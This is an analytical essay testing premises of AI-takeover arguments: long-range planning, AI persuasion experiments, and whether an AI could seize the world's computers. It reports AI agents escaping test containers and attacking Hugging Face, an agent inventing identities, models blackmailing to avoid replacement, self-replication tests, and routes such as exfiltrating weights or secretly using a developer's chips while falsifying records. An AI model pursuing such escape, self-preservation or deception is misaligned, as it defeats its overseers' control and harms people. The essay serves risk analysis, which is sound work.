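In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a more general case against long-range planning. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, including programming and hacking, but they think intelligence brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer. A sophisticated forecaster can do much better than a simple rule of thumb over a moderate period, but eventually the system being forecast becomes too unpredictable for either to have an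 advantage.

Barak and Edelman compare two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with AI engineers and advisers but a human chief executive. Both have excellent engineering, so the all-AI company wins only if its strategy is much better. They doubt that it would be, because elaborate strategies depend on long chains of moves and countermoves that the real world soon disrupts. They conclude that we will not see a single "nigh-omnipotent" AI pursuing long-term goals on its own.

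Barak and Edelman take part of their evidence from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it and earned three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

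That is weak evidence about AI, partly because the data come from Swedish conscripts and so cover only human levels of intelligence. Medical schools also select for exam results, whereas chief executives need contacts, ambition and luck as well, so we can't tell from the averages how much extra intelligence would help someone who already had the job. Chief executives' scores do rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest firms to 0.6 and then 0.85 at larger ones. This could mean that intelligence matters more in bigger and more complicated jobs.

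AI's record since 2022 fits Barak and Edelman's main claim fairly well. AI has far surpassed experts at finding proofs, where a computer can check each attempt, but has only matched them at forecasting events over weeks and months. Some of their supporting arguments look weaker now. They noted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved little outside games and simple settings, and argued that its training signal could shrink exponentially as tasks get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models much better at mathematics and programming. In both fields, though, a model can try the same problem repeatedly, which Barak and Edelman said was impossible in the real world.

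Nobody has yet tested forecasts over the longest horizons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasting platforms are well calibrated on short, clearly defined questions: events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It is unclear whether this holds for vaguer, long-range questions. We cannot score a ten-year forecast by a 2026 model until 2036.

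### Steering without a long forecast

How far ahead an agent can predict matters less if it can control events without long-range forecasts. A driver crossing a continent cannot predict the position of every car on the road, but reaches the other side by watching the road and steering.

Suppose a chaotic system's errors double every two days, and an agent wants to keep the system on a chosen path for 60 days. If the agent has to fix the whole plan at the start, the error will double 30 times, so by the horizon formula the first measurement must be about a billion times finer than the error it can tolerate. If the agent measures and corrects every two days, each measurement needs to be only twice as fine as that error. It still needs a forecast, but only for two days ahead.

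Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because it amplifies small pushes as well as small errors. In the early 1980s, NASA used the sensitive gravitational balance between the Earth, Moon and Sun to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, towards a comet with relatively little fuel. This works only when the controller knows the system well and can keep making corrections, because chaos amplifies other disturbances too.

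An agent can also avoid the unpredictable parts of the world or prepare for several outcomes. A farmer who builds a greenhouse no longer needs to know when the frost will come. Stockfish does not need to predict its opponent's next move if it has a good reply to every possible move. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan works only 12% of the time. If the agent can notice each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan 82%.

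Small advantages over short periods can also add up to a large one over a long period. If two companies started at the same size and one grew 1% more than the other every week, it would be about 177 times as large after ten years, even if it never planned more than a week ahead. I think this is the best answer to Barak and Edelman.

Long-range forecasts may give a machine little advantage, but it could build a commanding position through many short-range ones. This would work only if its rivals lacked equally good tools, and building such a position takes years.

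Feedback therefore makes much of premise 3 defensible. A superintelligence could achieve many large goals without Laplace's complete knowledge of the future, or even forecasts much longer than ours, but it would need frequent information about how things are going, the power to act on it, and time to recover from mistakes. Near-omnipotence requires all three in almost every situation, and they are often missing. For example, someone who releases a new organism into the wild may learn of a mistake only when it is too late to reverse.

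Opponents make steering events even harder because they can make corrections too. Reason's reviewer argues that markets and societies would respond to whatever a superintelligence did, and that some of their behaviour is computationally irreducible, which means no calculation can predict it faster than it happens. This overstates the difficulty, since human governments collect taxes and win wars despite the same uncertainty. But opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. A superintelligence playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses moves by rolling a die would win a third of the rounds on average, the same as any other player.

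A machine that relies on feedback would have the hardest time with a plan it can try only once. For example, if people would shut it down after a failed attempt to seize power, it could not learn from the failure and try again. It would need to forecast the outcome of that one attempt reliably, or test the parts of the plan without anyone noticing.

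## Could it talk almost anyone into almost anything?

A machine without hands has to get things done through people, at least at first. Premise 4 takes this ability to its limit: the machine can talk almost anyone into almost anything, including people who know what it is and distrust it. Persuasion comes in degrees, and four of them matter here:

1. Shifting average opinion. A large group agrees with some policy slightly more than before.
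2. Persuading many people of a particular claim. A large share of those who hear the AI's case come to believe something they had doubted.
3. Recruiting some willing helpers. Out of everyone the AI approaches, a few do what it asks.
4. Moving a chosen person. A specific individual, whom others have warned, acts against their own interests.

A nearly omnipotent AI would have to be able to persuade almost anyone it chose, because otherwise a general or a power-station engineer could refuse its requests. A takeover, however, might need only a few helpers. In Yudkowsky's protein scenario, for example, the AI needs someone to mix some vials and can use anyone who agrees. It would have to persuade a specific person only if its plan depended on them, such as the employee who guards the only computer it runs on.

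### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The largest experiments concern political opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, one of 19 language models argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the AI more persuasive.

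| What the researchers compared | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
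| Information about the person | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Bigger models were more persuasive, but persuasiveness rose slowly with size. If the trend continued in a straight line, a model trained with a million times as much computing power would shift opinion by only about 9.5 points more. A line extended that far is not very reliable, and a superintelligence might find methods that these models never tried. Training and instructions made more difference than size, and they are easy to change. Picking among drafts made a small open model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that the best combination of everything they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who started out opposed.

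A well-known earlier experiment seems to conflict with the small effect of personal information, but it did not measure that effect separately. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the experiment, which Salvi and colleagues ran with 900 people. GPT-4 with personal information about its listeners had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such information, which would turn an even chance into a 64% chance. Because both the persuader and the information differed, we cannot tell how much the information contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AIs that had the information with AIs that did not.

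*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

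| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments, which covered everyone but the canvassers, had an estimated effect above the AI's average. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that chatbots changed views on immigration more than videos of human advocates did, though the videos were under a minute long and could not answer questions.

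Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. This is good evidence that AI can persuade many people of a particular claim, though about half of those who had opposed it were not persuaded.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

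### Many claims, true or false

The AI probably beat champion debaters by writing more, and faster, rather than by finding the right words for each listener. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive both humans and machines were.

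The advantage of making more claims is limited by how fast people can read. The unrestricted AI made three times as many claims as the restricted one and moved opinion about 4 points further. If each tripling adds the same amount, the next would add about another 4 points, but the AI would have to make 111 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or about one every eight seconds. A more intelligent machine might instead choose better claims, but we can't tell from these experiments how much that would help.

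An AI's claims do not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all the AI's claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But in the 2026 experiments, people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up.

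Earlier work had suggested that AI persuasion tends to move people toward the truth. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4. Belief fell by about 20%, and Linch notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that the effect was still there two months later.

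Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its usual safeguards, was about as good at promoting conspiracies. One participant went from 49% to 99% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour.

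A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, lowered that participant's belief to 10%. On average, such corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments also cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points. For its lies to last, an AI would therefore have to keep its listeners away from honest AIs.

### Outside the laboratory

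Professional campaigners have long tried to change minds, with poor results. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) reviewed 40 field experiments and added nine new ones. Its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Campaigns did sometimes persuade voters, for example by contacting them long before election day, but that effect faded before anyone voted.

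Kalla later helped to test AI persuasion under more natural conditions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters spend four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot during that time and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, this amounts to 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the single conversation.

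Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers chose the topic because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and they added features that steered users towards economics. Even so, 40% of the group never saw the chatbot mention it. Those who did see it seem to have changed their views only slightly, with an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

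Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds very few. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly, though a party can lose even when its advertisements work. The results from one campaign that had AI text voters are more informative. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, but 10–20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments have agreed to listen, whereas elsewhere a persuader must first get their attention.

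Linch, who gives more weight to real-world effects than to experiments, places today's AI somewhere between the average person and the average professional persuader. That seems fair for persuasion in general, but it is less informative about recruitment. If 1.7% of voters reply and 10–20% of those stay for an hour, then 170 to 340 people in every 100,000 will talk to a political chatbot for an hour. That is too few to decide most elections, but more than enough for someone who needs a dozen helpers.

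### Finding willing helpers

Averages are poor evidence about the unusual people a recruiter wants. Suppose one person in 10,000 would do something risky for an AI that asked. An experiment with 3,160 participants would have a 73% chance of including no such person, but an AI that wrote to ten million people would reach about a thousand. If the AI needed one particular engineer, however, and that engineer was typical, it would almost certainly fail.

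So far, experiments have tested only small favours, which are far from mixing unknown chemicals for a stranger. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The effect came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second study. In a separate test against professional fundraisers, AI got people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity.

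An AI could get people to do some things by paying them. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest. A financial market maker profits by making trades easier for both sides, and an AI could similarly look for deals that benefit both itself and its helpers. It might be superhumanly good at this without being good at manipulation. Such deals would get an AI many of the things it might want from people, such as rented computers or a laboratory test. They would not work when the action plainly harms the person who takes it, unless the AI could hide the harm.

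More people can be talked into something if they are deceived. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most experimenters have ethical reasons to limit manipulation, but one group in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post under anonymous accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o sometimes pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. According to Linch, it did better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users.

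Influence campaigns have already recruited helpers who did not know whom they were helping. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they hired local people, who did research in good faith and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used them to place nearly 100 articles. Their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little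 attention.

Tadepalli calls such operations ineffective, partly because none of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale. That evidence is out of date, because OpenAI has since put the Russian campaign in Category 5, the first operation it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the scale measures how far a campaign spreads, and a story can spread widely without convincing many people. The Russian operators also used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and the hiring seems to have been ordinary human deceit. If a few people with a false name could do it, a superintelligence presumably could too.

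Other people might help an AI because they care about it. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and, as The Washington Post reported, invited a lawyer to represent it. Google fired him. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. That October, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people.

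Attachment can also accompany dangerous acts. Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion on the chatbot app Replika before he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, but he had made the plan earlier, and the judge found that he had become psychotic, so we cannot tell how much difference its encouragement made.

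These relationships are the most important thing missing from the averages. Velez and colleagues gave their participants 12 weeks with a chatbot, but few people fall in love with a chatbot on a research platform, and the researchers had told this one to be restrained. An AI that spent years as somebody's closest friend would have far more influence over that person than any experiment has measured.

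### A person who is on guard

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than we tend to think. If our ancestors had usually lost out by believing what others told them, humans would have evolved to stop listening. Communication survived because listeners compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Mercier thinks mass propaganda mostly fails unless it tells people what they were already inclined to believe.

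The experiments on false claims suggest that this vigilance is weak when people are unsure about a subject and cannot quickly check the claims. It also evolved to deal with human liars, who cannot produce dozens of plausible claims in 15 minutes. But Mercier's argument is stronger when the stakes are higher. Someone who wrongly believes a conspiracy theory usually loses little, whereas a guard who releases a dangerous machine could lose everything, and so has much more reason to be suspicious.

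Warnings partly protect people from AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. This warning cut the change in their political views by 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for gave no detectable further protection.

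People may even be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued with people about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who thought they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. They were also more likely to be persuaded.

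The best-known attempt to test whether an AI could persuade a determined guard is a role-play. In 2002, Yudkowsky twice played an AI confined to a computer, and volunteers who were sure they would never release it played the guard. Each pair exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and both guards let the AI out. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky reports that he later played three more games after people offered stakes of thousands of dollars, and that he won the first and lost the other two.

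The games show that a confident guard can give in, but little else. Yudkowsky won three of five, so his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, and the guards were volunteers who already found the question interesting. He has kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what worked. The guards risked only money or pride, and the rules made them keep talking, whereas a real guard can walk away. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, but we don't know how often even he would succeed against a guard who believed the danger was real.

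A real attacker might use deception or blackmail instead of argument. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had suspected that the first message was a scam, but the call removed the doubt. Blackmail doesn't require deception. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), several leading models threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair in order to avoid being replaced. Because the scenario was simulated, it is evidence about what models might try, but not about whether the blackmail would work.

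Impersonation and blackmail could sway people whom no argument would. But blackmail requires a secret worth protecting, which not everyone has, and impersonation requires something the victim trusts, such as a familiar voice. Organisations can respond by confirming requests through a separate channel or requiring several people to agree. If three guards each independently have a 10% chance of giving in, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand.

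Experiments have clearly established the first two of the four levels, shifting average opinion and persuading many people of a particular claim, but only among people who sit through the conversation, and mostly for weeks or months. The direct evidence on recruiting helpers covers only small favours, but human operators recruit helpers using false names and modest pay, and it would be surprising if a superintelligence could not. Nobody has shown that an AI can reliably make a specific person who has been warned act against their own interests, and near-omnipotence would require this to work on almost everyone.

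Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human manipulators in the near future (*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, 2026). That would make it very dangerous. But cult leaders are among the best human manipulators, and they usually work for years on followers who chose to join them. Most people who hear a cult's message never join. An AI could be far more persuasive than any cult leader and still fail to persuade most people.

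## Could it take control of the world's computers?

An AI that cannot persuade the owner of a computer to let it in may still be able to break in. Premise 5 requires much more than that, though. The AI has to get enough computers to run itself on a vast scale, and it has to stop its opponents from switching them off. That takes at least five steps:

1. Find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let an attacker do what its owner did not permit.
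2. Gain access to particular computers, through such flaws or with stolen passwords.
3. Spread from the first computers to many others.
4. Obtain hardware that can run a large AI model.
5. Keep the hardware after people discover what has happened.

An attacker can be very good at the early steps and still fail at the later ones. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over about 600,000 devices, mostly cameras and home routers, and attackers used such devices to make major websites unreachable for much of a day. But no camera or router has anywhere near enough memory to hold a large language model.

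### Finding flaws

AI is already extremely good at the first step. In October 2026, OpenAI had AI agents search for security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), the agents first narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code. They then tried to trigger each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, wrote programs to exploit the real ones, and drafted repairs.

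OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 distinct flaws that give an attacker full control of a machine. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) adds that the agents started with 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. The work cost $1,279 for each of the 948, while hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for one such exploit. In July an earlier model had found only 166, at about $3,100 each. The October run found more than five times as many, even though Linux developers had spent three more months on repairs, so Linux clearly still had many such flaws.

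All 948 are local flaws, which are useful only to someone who already has limited access to the machine. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the exploits, about 2%, worked in the hardened setup that Google uses for its kernelCTF hacking contest. But human contestants and their tools had managed only 26 there in all of 2026.

Other models have found flaws that need no prior access. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working on its own, wrote an exploit that runs code remotely on servers with the FreeBSD operating system. Many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, a system known mainly for its security, for 27 years.

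### Getting in and spreading

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the next two steps on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI has to attack from start to finish. It also measures the length of the individual hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in 2026 that this length, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Two newer models then beat the trend, and did so well on the longest tasks that the tests could no longer measure them properly.

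In the spring, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network in six of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute then built harder test networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no attack route planted by its designers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

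The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were also off, but that matters less here because safeguards that a developer can switch off would presumably not hold back a superintelligence trying to seize computers.

Real attacks give some idea of what happens when people do respond. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and humans stepped in at a few decision points. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

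By July 2026, AI agents had carried out a cyberattack without a human attacker. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, according to Defense One (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. SecurityWeek describes how agents got out of one container (a walled-off part of a computer), gained full control of the machine underneath and moved through connected systems. The attack involved a Linux kernel flaw, which illustrates how a local flaw becomes dangerous once an attacker has another way in. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot.

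The AI Security Institute had a smaller incident that month. Its *Incident Report* says it gave agents with open internet access a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused the code. Some of the agents wrongly believed they could not solve the challenge within its rules, but others behaved this way even with the correct instructions. The previous December, the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had said that no model in the institute's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

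All of these attacks involved a limited number of organisations. The easiest way to spread across the world would be through a supplier that many organisations share. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which was still less than 1% of all Windows machines. A superintelligence could attack many suppliers at once, but the world's computers run many different kinds of software, and each intrusion is another chance for somebody to notice.

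### Can an AI copy itself?

An agent can break into somebody else's server while the model that directs it stays on its developer's chips. In that case, the agent stops as soon as the developer stops the model. To keep running after that, the AI would have to copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run them on hardware the developer doesn't control. Accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe agents moving between systems, but they don't describe a model setting up copies of itself elsewhere.

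The AI Security Institute designed RepliBench in 2025 to measure self-replication, which it divides into 20 families of tasks, such as renting a server, copying weights out of a protected system and staying active on a computer. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the families, and on 9 when tested on only the hardest versions. It could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that year, put the best success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

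The RepliBench scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a score of 50% means that a single attempt works only about 7% of the time:

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067.

An AI would not get ten attempts to escape if people shut it down after the first failure. However, these scores are from well before the models that solved Zero Energy, and today's models would probably do much better.

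Copying the weights also takes time. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. Over a data centre's connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying it would take about 13 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that developers limit how much data can leave the data centre where they keep a model. If only a gigabyte a day could get out, copying the same model would take almost three years. The limit would have to hold against an AI that is very good at hacking, so developers would probably need to build the limit into separate hardware.

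### Where the chips are

A stolen model needs suitable chips to run on, and these are concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined about 500 large systems and found that the United States had roughly 75% of their computing power and China 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total. The largest system, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power. Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. About 75 sites the size of Colossus would hold them all.

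Billions of other computers exist, but they are poor substitutes. Take the trillion-parameter model again. A good consumer graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model takes

1,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 42 cards.

An AI could take over 42 home computers and put a different part of the model on each. To produce one token, the computers would have to pass a list of perhaps 16,000 numbers from home to home. The list is about 32 kilobytes, which takes 13 milliseconds to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. If the signal also takes 30 milliseconds to reach the next home, each step takes 43 milliseconds, and the 42 steps for one token take about 1.8 seconds.

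A data centre might produce 50 tokens a second from the same model. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens to find its algorithm for 3-SAT. Produced one after another, those would take about three days in the data centre and almost ten months on the home computers. The home computers could work on many problems at the same time, because one can process a new token while the others handle earlier ones. But each train of thought would be slow, so a machine that is supposed to think thousands of times faster than people would lose that advantage.

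Home computers are also unreliable. If each is switched on 95% of the time, all 42 are on together only 12% of the time, so the AI would need many spares. Still, a model can be run across home computers on a small scale. In 2022 the Petals project ran one with 176 billion parameters on volunteers' graphics cards over the internet, at about one token a second.

The AI could use a smaller model. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the number of cards to 21, and a model with 30 billion parameters stored that way fits on a single card. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* points out that small models are also easier to steal, while a model that needs many chips to run is of little use to a thief who lacks them. The AI Security Institute found that in 2026 the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged behind the best by less than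 its 2025 estimate of 6 to 10 months. Better algorithms should keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, but defenders would benefit from this too. Genewein and colleagues suggest that contests such as cyber-defence may require larger models that need much more compute, and that as AI gets cheaper, both attackers and defenders have a reason to use far more of it.

Renting is a more serious possibility. One server with eight recent data-centre chips can hold the whole terabyte. At an illustrative price of $4 per chip per hour, it would cost about $280,000 a year, which a capable AI could plausibly earn or steal. The AI would need to pass identity checks, but a human helper could do that for it. A few copies of a stolen model could survive for a long time on rented servers, where they would look like any other customer's workload.

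But Premise 5 requires a vast scale. If each server could run 100 copies of the AI at once, a million copies would need 10,000 servers with a total of 80,000 chips, which would cost $2.8 billion a year. Few customers rent that much capacity, and their suppliers know who they are. Stealing it would be no easier to hide, because the owners would notice their own work slowing down.

An AI might do better by staying on its developer's computers. The company that trains a superintelligence already runs it on a huge number of chips, and the AI may be writing the software that decides what those chips do. If it could run unauthorised work there and falsify the records, it would avoid most of the difficulty of steps 2, 3 and 4. The concentration of chips would then help it, since taking over a few companies' systems would give it most of the world's AI computing. The hardware constraint is therefore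 a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI spreads across home computers like a virus, but a much weaker one to scenarios in which it subverts its own developer.

### Attack and defence

An AI that finds flaws can also repair them. OpenAI's agents drafted repairs for all of the 948 Linux flaws. Schneier reports in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* that an AI system found all twelve flaws that the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, announced in January 2026. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of flaws repaired in each Linux release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

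Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their code before they release it, they know how their own networks work, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. But people still have to check and install the repairs. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI concedes that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that many maintainers of free software have more reports than they can handle. When its ten-day Linux run ended, the kernel had repairs for 61 flaws, and repairs for another 43 were on the way, according to Radar Digital.

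Even then, the repaired version has to be installed on each machine. In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers, including some at many hospitals in England, through a flaw that Microsoft had repaired two months earlier. After the July 2026 attack, the US cybersecurity agency recommended repairing the Linux flaw by August 30 and gave federal agencies until September 10 to repair another. Both dates were weeks after the agents had used the flaws. Some factory machines and medical devices never get updates. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because an AI can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

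Who wins this race depends on which side has the better AI. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, of which an attacker's AI can find 300. If the defenders use an equally good AI first, they will find mostly the same flaws and can repair nearly all of those the attacker could use. If the defenders' AI is weaker and repairs 95% of the flaws but misses 15 of the attacker's 300, the attacker still has 15 ways in and may need only one.

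Today, the developers of the strongest models can let defenders use them before anyone else. Premise 5 is awkward because a hostile superintelligence would be both the strongest model and the attacker.

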